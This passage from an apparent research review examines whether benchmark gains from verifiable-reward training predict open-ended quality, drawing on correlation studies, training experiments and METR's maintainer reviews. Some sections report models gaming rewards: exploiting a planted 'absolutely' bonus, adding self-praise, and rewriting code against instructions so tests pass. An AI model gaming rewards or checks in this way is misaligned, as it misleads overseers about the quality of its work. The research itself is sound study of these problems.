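*RSI Arena* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmark results and human ratings across ten models, and 0.72 after adjusting for answer style. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The two benchmarks that correlated best with human ratings, at 0.95 and 0.85, are not verifiable, because both use a model to rate chat answers. Two verifiable benchmarks, SciCode (scientific programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), correlated at 0.82 and 0.77.

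*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) also found agreement outside English. People compared models' answers to 47 questions in Estonian, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' scores on school-style exams.

Older results vary much more. *Project MPG* (2024) gives a rank correlation of 0.85 between Chatbot Arena and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while *Auto-Arena* (2024) gives 0.56 for the same pair, based on nine models. The choice of models can evidently change the correlation a lot. In *MixEval* (2024), the coding benchmark MBPP correlated strongly with another coding benchmark (0.83) but weakly with human preference (0.28).

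The most favourable result comes from Zhu, who predicted models' ratings on GDPval, a test based on real occupational tasks, from their scores on the 11 other benchmarks. The predictions had an R² of 0.88 for models left out of the fitting. GDPval ratings come from head-to-head comparisons of finished work, so they measure something fairly close to open-ended quality. However, Zhu doesn't make clear whether people or model judges compared the work, and three of the 11 benchmarks used for prediction also involve work-like tasks.

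### How much of this is size?

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the general factor might partly measure size. Ryan Kearns tried to separate the two in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026). He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles that involve tasks such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

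The average rank correlation between the 19 parts was 0.64. For each part, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, if the curve predicts 60% and the model scores 66%, the remainder is 6 points. The average correlation between these remainders was 0.48. Size therefore explains only some of the agreement. A model that beats the prediction for its size on one part tends to beat it on others too. Better training data or longer training could produce this pattern.

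Kearns also compared several latent-factor models. In the ordinary version, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests share, and model size predicted this factor with an R² of 0.47. His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, takes size as an input and treats each ability as a coefficient times the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder. The abilities then determine the scores. This model produced three substantial factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the single dominant factor had been a proxy for size.

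His results don't fully support this conclusion. The new version added size, but it also transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve. When he applied the transformation without adding size, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same split as in the new version. So the transformation, rather than the addition of size, broke up the dominant factor.

Kearns then tested how well the ability estimates predicted scores on a held-out part of the benchmark. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Predictions from size alone had a much larger error of 3.56, which is further evidence that the scores contain information beyond size. All this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the abilities help with open-ended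 work.

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date predicted the general factor with an R² of about 0.5. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to +33 points. Release date and information about scale, without any other test scores, explained 46% of the variation in scores on the four work-like benchmarks.

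### Why a training method can break the pattern

Finished models differ in size, data, date and developer effort all at once. As in the surrogate paradox, such shared causes can make two scores correlate strongly even though a training method affects them differently. In a simple example, a model's benchmark score is B = s + u and the rating of its essays is Q = s + v. The term s is the effect of scale, which helps with both, while u and v are everything else that affects each score. The three are independent. Across models, s has a variance of 9, and u and v each have a variance of 1. The correlation between B and Q is

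9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

A developer now trains one of the models on mathematics in a way that raises u by 3 points and changes nothing else. The benchmark score rises by 3 points. A line fitted across the original models would predict that the essay rating rises by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, but the rating doesn't change. Data on a thousand more models would make the line more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Even if half of all models had received this training, the correlation would still be 0.81, so the problem would be hard to see in a table of scores.

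If the training had raised s by 3 instead, the essay rating would have risen by the full 3 points.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that correspond to these cases. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, but training on mathematics should help with essays only in the deep one. Altman's account of GPT-5.2's neglected prose fits the contingent world better, though one release isn't enough to decide between them.

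### Models with uneven strengths

After accounting for the general factor, researchers still find groups of tests on which some models do better than their overall level would predict. In Epoch AI's analysis, the largest component explained about half the variation in scores. Models with high values on the second component did relatively well at operating a computer or completing a series of actions, and relatively poorly at vision and very hard mathematics. The models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

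Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its capability estimate implied. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected, while Google's Gemini models did better. Developers can evidently improve some abilities more than others.

Researchers disagree about how many factors to count. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identifies three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), but from only 29 models. Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. With linear prediction methods, three factors predicted the work-like benchmarks slightly better than an average of the other scores did (R² of 0.81 rather than 0.77), but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. The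 extra factors are therefore at best a refinement.

None of these analyses could easily find a separate factor for good prose, because a factor shows up only when several tests depend on it, and most of these tables contain few or no writing tests.

### Close contests

Correlations also depend on how different the models are. Epoch AI points out that its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When a benchmark covers only recent models, its rankings can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

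In the essay example, the correlation was 0.9 when scale had a variance of 9. If the models are closer in scale, so that the variance is 1, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With a variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.2. The relationship between scale and quality hasn't changed, but the other influences now account for a larger share of the differences between models.

Leading models are often this close. On Ho and colleagues' scale in late 2025, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) were 1.05 units apart. For someone choosing among those ten, the correlation would have been much weaker than it was across the whole table.

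*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five recent models by their performance in dialogue games. Of the ten pairs of models, eight came in the same order on LMArena, but only five did on BrowseComp, a test of web research, which is what chance would produce. Nemotron-3-Ultra came third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena's full leaderboard. Five models are too few to establish a general rate of disagreement, but a buyer who chose Nemotron-3-Ultra for conversation because of its game results would probably have been disappointed.

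A benchmark's scores can still agree with human ratings when only the strongest models are compared. *WildBench* (2024) reports correlations separately for the best six of 14 models, because new models will mostly compete with the best existing ones. Its scores agreed with human ratings particularly well among those six. But WildBench uses a model judge to assess answers to real users' requests, so this doesn't show that scores on a mathematics or coding test would agree with human ratings as well.

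### What the rankings can support

Benchmarks are a reasonable way to choose between very unequal models. Someone who needs help with legal memos and has no time to compare samples should pick GPT-5 over GPT-4. Even then, the lower-scoring model may be better in a particular respect. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the same scale, more than half a unit below GPT-5, yet some users preferred its prose to that of GPT-5.2, the successor to GPT-5.

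The rankings provide only a *prior*, or starting estimate, of how likely a training method is to improve open-ended work. They establish what Schultzberg calls cross-system validity, not the trial-level surrogacy that a forecast requires. The prior should be higher if the method raised scores on many kinds of test that the training didn't target, because a rise in a shared ability would have that effect. If a model trained on mathematics improves only at mathematics, the gain is weak evidence that its essays will improve.

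## Training experiments scored on both kinds of task

A training experiment removes most of the differences that make finished models hard to compare. Researchers take one model, train copies of it in different ways, and test every copy on both verifiable benchmarks and open-ended tasks. Most published experiments use small models, but they provide the most direct evidence on whether gains transfer.

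### Varying only the prompts and the reward

Comparisons between RLVR and training on human preferences usually change both the prompts and the reward. An RLVR run uses mathematics problems and an answer checker, while a preference run uses everyday requests and a reward model. If the preference run produces the better assistant, either the requests or the reward model could be the reason. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two.

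They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. It is a *base model*, meaning it has finished pre-training but has not yet been trained to answer requests. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times, and all runs used the same algorithm and almost identical settings.

Each run took its prompts from competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), chat requests (such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong), or a mixture of these. The reward came either from a checker, which compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a known answer. Chat requests have no known answers, so no run could use the checker on them.

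To measure open-ended quality, the researchers had a model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judge answers to two sets of requests. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is a win rate adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 challenging requests, and the comparison is with an older version of GPT-4. The table gives the main results, in per cent. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

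| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
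| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RLVR on mathematics problems raised a model's score by 8.2 points on MATH500 and by 25.6 points on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to ordinary requests. The training rewarded only correct final answers to the mathematics problems, so training on checkable tasks can raise open-ended scores substantially.

But the size of the benchmark gain did not predict the size of the open-ended gain. The run on chat prompts scored slightly lower on MATH500 than the run with mathematics and a checker, but twice as high on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues report eight reinforcement learning runs, including two that used the checker for half the prompts and the reward model for the other half. Across the eight, the correlation between MATH500 and AlpacaEval is only 0.08. Adding the untrained model as a ninth point raises it to 0.75, because that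 model did badly on both. This is the pooling problem again, because MATH500 separates trained from untrained models, which the developer could already tell apart, but doesn't help to choose among the trained ones.

Eight runs can't establish that the two effects are unrelated in general. Their MATH500 scores span only 3.4 points, and with 500 problems, each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The experiment does show that training methods whose MATH500 scores are barely distinguishable can differ greatly in their effect on open-ended work.

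The benefit of the reward model also depended on the prompts. Replacing the checker with it added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 when they were web questions. A likely explanation, from Yin and colleagues, is that two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reward model can judge, whereas two answers to a broader question can differ in many ways besides correctness. Adding more checkable data did not substitute for using the reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

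### How far to trust the open-ended scores

No human rated any of these answers. The judge is a language model with biases, and a reward model trained on human preferences may share them. Part of the chat run's lead could then come from a style that such models score highly.

Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts made answers longer: the median AlpacaEval answer had 729 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 434 to 440 in the two runs that used only a checker. But AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the chat run still led mathematics RLVR by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. Runs with two smaller reward models scored lower on AlpacaEval, at about 54, but still far above the checker runs.

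A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the runs in the same order but gave them much lower win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The mathematics RLVR run fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the chat run from 61.2% to 21.9%. Because the win rates depend so heavily on the judge, they don't measure how good the answers are in absolute terms.

These checks support the finding that the trained runs differ from one another. They provide less support for the finding that RLVR improved on the base model, because the second judge didn't assess the base model's answers and those answers lacked the data needed for the style adjustment. Since a win rate can't be negative, the gain from RLVR under the second judge is at most 8.9 points, about a third of the original 25.6.

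The experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size, showed the same pattern. Mathematics RLVR scored 82.4 on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval, while the chat run scored 81.0 and 63.6. All the tests used one request and one answer, written without a separate reasoning stage, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents that work through a task in many steps.

### Learning to answer at all

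A base model can improve a lot just by learning to answer. It learned in pre-training to continue text, so it may answer a question and then keep writing. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Base reached the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of requests before RLVR on mathematics and on 3.2% afterward. A model that must state a final answer to get its reward has to learn to stop, which helps with almost any request.

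The timing fits this explanation. The AlpacaEval score was still 3.0 after one pass through the mathematics prompts. It reached 27.2 after five passes, and ten more added only 2.7 points. The chat run's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2 between the fifth and fifteenth passes. The mathematics gain came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of MATH500 problems, while answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

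To measure what a training method adds beyond teaching a model to answer requests, researchers have to start from a model that can already do so. Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to answer requests, and its AlpacaEval score rose by only 2.5 points. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) provide another test in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B to think before answering, using about 6,000 examples written by a Google model. They then trained it for 120 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, chat requests, or an equal mixture of the two. The mathematics run raised the MATH500 score from 18.8 to 24.7 and left the AlpacaEval score slightly lower.

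The table shows what RLVR on mathematics did to five starting models, in order of their AlpacaEval scores beforehand.

| Starting model | Experiment | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Yin and colleagues | 71.6 → 79.8 | 4.3 → 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Yin and colleagues | 68.4 → 82.4 | 14.2 → 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yin and colleagues | 43.6 → 46.8 | 20.8 → 23.3 |
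| Llama-3.1-8B, taught to answer | Bhaskar and colleagues | 18.8 → 24.7 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after the chat run | Yin and colleagues | 79.2 → 80.4 | 61.2 → 52.2 |

The better the model already was at answering requests, the less it gained from mathematics training, and the model in the last row lost 9 points. These comparisons are imperfect because the two groups used different judges, the Llama models come from another family, and Llama-3.2 also improved less at mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The loss in the last row is also uncertain, because the same model's Arena-Hard score rose from 79.4 to 80.2. Still, Llama-3.1 gained almost 6 points on MATH500, but its chat did not improve.

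Bhaskar and colleagues also scored a model that other researchers had trained on mathematics, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 35.4 on AlpacaEval, against 4.5 for the base model. Using the same judge, the team therefore found a large open-ended gain when training started from a base model, but none when it started from a model that could already answer questions. This difference largely explains why the two papers seem to conflict. Most of the open-ended benefit of mathematics training seems to be something a model needs to learn only once. For a company considering more mathematics training for its finished chatbot, the relevant results are at the bottom of the table.

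A developer can also improve both kinds of skill in one training run. In the experiment on Llama-3.1, the model trained on the equal mixture of mathematics and chat scored 24.0 on MATH500 and 39.0 on AlpacaEval, while the model trained on chat alone scored 19.4 and 52.3. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the mixture included half as much training on each task as a run on that task alone. It still kept nearly all the benefit to mathematics and part of the benefit to chat.

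### Transfer to other subjects

Two larger studies tested whether training on one subject helps with others, and they appear to disagree. Both scored every task against known answers, so neither measured open-ended quality. They are still relevant because if gains in mathematics don't carry over to medical questions with known answers, there is less reason to expect them to carry over to medical advice.

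Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with RLVR and to 49.8 with fine-tuning on long solutions. On four tests that need little reasoning, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with RLVR but fell to 21.1 with fine-tuning.

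A forecast based on the mathematics scores alone would have been badly wrong about one of these methods. However, about 60% of RLVR's gain on the four easier tests came from one of them, CoQA, which consists of questions asked in a conversation. The base model scored only 10% on CoQA, so this may be another case of learning to answer. The score on a test of following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

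Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to drift from the model's original behaviour, which they say is greater under imitation than under RLVR. RLVR did change the model's word probabilities less. But on the easier tests, their measure of change in the model's internal representations was 36.9 for RLVR and 38.2 for fine-tuning on long solutions. That small difference can hardly explain a 32-point gap in scores.

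In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results when they compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code, and questions from fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the trained models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics or code tended to improve at both, but lost 0.3 points on the questions from law, medicine and the other fields.

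Individual models varied widely around the averages. In one family trained by the same method on code, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained 25 on code and 24 elsewhere. Across all 18 models, the correlation between gains inside and outside the training subjects is 0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.5. These results are among the few that resemble the record of past changes that Schultzberg's method requires. They don't support the prediction claim, even for tasks with known answers, though 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

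Hu and colleagues then trained their own models, which removes most of the other differences. After training on 40,000 mathematics problems, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from a larger one gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Outside mathematics, then, one model got worse and the other improved, although the researchers stress that both gained more in mathematics. The starting model seems to matter a great deal, as it did for AlpacaEval, and it probably explains much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues, who began with a base model.

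### Thinking before writing

RLVR usually trains models to write out a long chain of reasoning, often called *thinking*, before they answer. If this skill is general, thinking should improve essays as well as proofs. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without thinking on two writing and two mathematics benchmarks. Its cleanest comparison used the same model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off.

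| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH500 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 67.3 |

With thinking, the AIME score more than tripled and the writing scores hardly changed, though points on such different scales aren't strictly comparable. WritingBench could evidently register a larger improvement than thinking produced, because training the same model on writing tasks raised the score from 71.8 to 78.4, and to 83.8 with the researchers' full method. A model judge supplied the reward in that training, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's taste.

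To find the reason, Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in the models' reasoning. On mathematics, the models often checked an answer or went back to try another approach, and these steps helped them. RLVR had strengthened these habits in mathematics, but when the same models wrote, they mostly planned and rarely checked or reconsidered anything. This suggests that models need to practise self-correction on writing before they use it there, although labels from a language model are weak evidence about why a method fails.

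Thinking helped more when Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on chat. They used a reward model to train pairs of models on the same everyday requests, with one model in each pair thinking before it answered and the other answering directly. In the pair trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the thinking model averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for the other, but scored lower on MATH500 (45.2 against 50.6). Thinking improved chat without a matching gain in mathematics, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues saw with writing.

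The researchers also ran a small blind human comparison of two models trained from plain Llama-3.1-8B. The thinking model's answer ranked above the other model's on 31 of 50 requests. This agrees with the model judges, but a result like it could occur by chance if each model were equally likely to rank higher.

### Correct, but not what people would write

Even within a single task, a checker may capture only part of what people want. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs using 22,000 faulty programs, each with unit tests and a fix written by a person. Human programmers usually change as little as possible, and the prompt told the model not to rewrite everything. RLVR made the model much better at passing the tests, but the model often rewrote the program from scratch anyway.

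The researchers' remedy was to train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell human fixes from the model's own. The reward for each fix is then

reward = (1 if the fix passes the tests, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it).

A fix that passes the tests and looks 70% likely to be human-written gets a reward of 0.7, and a fix that fails gets 0 however human it looks. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with RLVR, and the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. The two methods had similar test scores but produced very different patches. However, small edits are only one part of a good fix, and nobody asked programmers which patches they preferred.

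In a second experiment, the model wrote short stories. The comparison method is again called RLVR, but its reward came from a model judge that compared each story with a human one, so it was not verifiable in this report's sense. Training on both the judge's preference and the discriminator raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the judge's preference alone gave a marginally higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. The win rate doesn't capture this sameness because it scores each story separately.

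### Testing a method with the answers hidden

The experiments so far concern the transfer route. On the test-bed route, researchers hide the known answers during training and use them only for scoring.

A well-known example is **weak-to-strong generalisation**, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since such models didn't exist, they let a small model stand in for the human supervisor. The design has three parts, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also uses:

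1. A weak supervisor learns from the correct labels, then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
2. A strong student, usually a larger model, learns only from the weak supervisor's labels.
3. A ceiling model, with the same capacity as the student, learns from the correct labels and serves only for comparison.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

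If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that merely copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues tried this on language tasks with known answers and on preference modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person chose. Students recovered a good deal of the gap on many of the language tasks but much less of it in preference modelling. Researchers who had tested the method only on the language tasks, which are easier to check, would have been too optimistic about it.

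Later work has applied the design directly to preferences. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the weak model first learns to score replies by training on human choices. It then scores pairs of new replies, and the strong model trains on those pairs as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring reply in each.

Recovery figures for the two kinds of task need careful comparison because their labels mean different things. The label for a quiz question is the correct answer, while the label for a pair of replies is one person's choice, and another person might have chosen differently. This disagreement limits how well the ceiling model can do. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points on a quiz but only 10 points for preferences, a 2-point error in the student's score changes the recovery by about 7 percentage points on the quiz and 20 for preferences.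 Full recovery on preferences would show only that the student predicts people's choices as well as a model trained on those choices, not that the chosen replies were accurate or useful.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues includes a more recent test of this kind and also reports open-ended scores. Their reward model, which is meant for chat, graded mathematics solutions without seeing the answers. Training with it recovered 88% of the checker's gain on MATH500 (7.2 of 8.2 points) and 73% on the AIME contests, but only 4% on OlympiadBench, where training with the checker had gained just 2.6 points. The reward model can evidently recognise good solutions to many problems. Yet the model trained with it on mathematics scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained with it on chat scored 61.2. The success on mathematics did not indicate how much the same reward would achieve on chat requests.

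Failing such a test is often more informative than passing it. Damani and colleagues trained one version of their bug-fixing model with the discriminator alone and used the unit tests only to score it afterwards. The model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Without the tests, someone might have assumed these tidy patches worked. Looking human was not enough to make the patches correct, and it is probably not enough to make a legal memo correct either.

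When a method passes, researchers learn that its training signal carries information about correctness on tasks of that type. But a mathematics problem with a hidden answer key still differs from an essay, because researchers can check the results against the key after training, and an essay has no key. They can use human ratings instead, but then the final score depends on the same kind of judgement that the method was supposed to learn from, and a mistake that raters share will count as a success.

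Researchers can test whether a model exploits a flawed reward on open-ended tasks by planting the flaw themselves. Bhaskar and colleagues gave a bonus to any chat answer that contained the word "absolutely", so they could detect exploitation without judging the quality of the answers. After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's answers and 19% of the other model's, and by step 100 both used it in almost every answer. Such a test can expose only the flaws that researchers think to plant. In the runs without the bonus, the share of answers containing self-praise rose by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for the other.

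## Work that passes the tests but is not accepted

Other researchers have asked programmers whether they would use AI-written code, though nobody asked this about the patches from the bug-fixing experiment. Each software project has *maintainers*, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. Comparing their decisions with test results for the same patches shows how often a patch that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use.

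METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an early comparison in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original developers' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could have merged unchanged.

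Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that patches that passed would take 26 minutes to repair on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task. The model had therefore done useful work but had not finished the job. Faults other than broken functionality were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed (75% and 73%, respectively, had formatting or similar errors). Four patches are too few to establish a pattern, and METR hadn't checked how many human patches its reviewers would have rejected.

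### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) used a better design. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models (GPT-5 and four versions of Claude) for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

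The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. This matters because reviewers may hold AI code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers on how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automatic checks. For changes that only added tests, 79.5% were willing if a person had written the change and 61.5% if an AI had. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the author of some patches from their style.

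METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they judged human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers evidently differ over the last details, so even an excellent model is unlikely to reach a merge rate of 100%. METR therefore divides each merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

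### The gap in level and the gap in improvement

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates (standard error 2.7). Because of this gap in *level*, someone who reads a score of 60% as "the model can resolve 60% of real issues" will be too optimistic.

To judge whether a training method improves quality, we need to know how much of the gain in test pass rate carries over to maintainers' decisions. Suppose 50% of an old model's patches and 70% of a new one's pass the tests, while maintainers accept 25% and 45%. The maintainers' acceptance rate is 25 points below the test pass rate for both models, but it rises by the same 20 points. If maintainers instead accept 25% and 30%, only a quarter of the gain carries over. A large gap between the two rates can therefore exist in either case.

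METR estimated that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1 to 20 points, which includes zero. The table shows how both gaps change depending on which data METR used. Standard errors are in brackets, and all rows except the second use adjusted merge rates.

| Data | Gap in level (points) | Gap in yearly improvement (points) |
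|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is large in every row. The 68% baseline is based on only 47 patches, but if the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

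The improvement gap is much less stable. Among models that led the field when they came out, it shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the estimate is very imprecise. In scikit-learn, merge rates appear to have risen faster than test scores. The unadjusted gap is partly an artefact, even though it looks more convincing. A model that went from useless to as good as the human developers would gain 100 points on the tests but only 68 points in merge rate with these maintainers.

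Even a real gap of 9.6 points wouldn't show that the tests had become a worse guide. If maintainers always accept the same share of the patches that pass, their merge rate rises by fewer points than the test score. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply an average test score of roughly 58%, rising by 28 points a year, and an average adjusted merge rate of 33%, rising by 18 points a year. Relative to its average, the merge rate rose slightly faster than the test score. The two measures agree partly because METR counted a patch as merged only if it also passed the tests.

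*Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more pessimistic view of the same merge rates, concluding that models had not improved at programming for over a year. A constant fitted to the other models' merge rates predicted each model's rate better than a rising line did, with an average squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. But with five noisy points, a constant can easily beat a line even when there is a real upward trend. One commenter also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones.

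The study doesn't isolate the effect of a training method, because its five models come from two companies and differ in much more than how much RLVR they received.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, METR found little increase in the merge rate, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

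Models with similar test results can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR also estimated each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was slightly longer than Opus 4's when based on the tests (39 minutes to 35), but shorter when based on the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

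The models had one attempt at each problem and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' continuous integration tools, which automatically test and check each change, and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

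Better tests could close part of the gap without human review. *SWE-ABS* (2026) took 30 leading agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran them against stronger tests designed to catch plausible but wrong solutions. The new tests rejected 19.71% of the patches, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, according to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). But tests that check what a program does can't detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

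### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also reject acceptable work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

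In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, because the original developer fixed all three at once.

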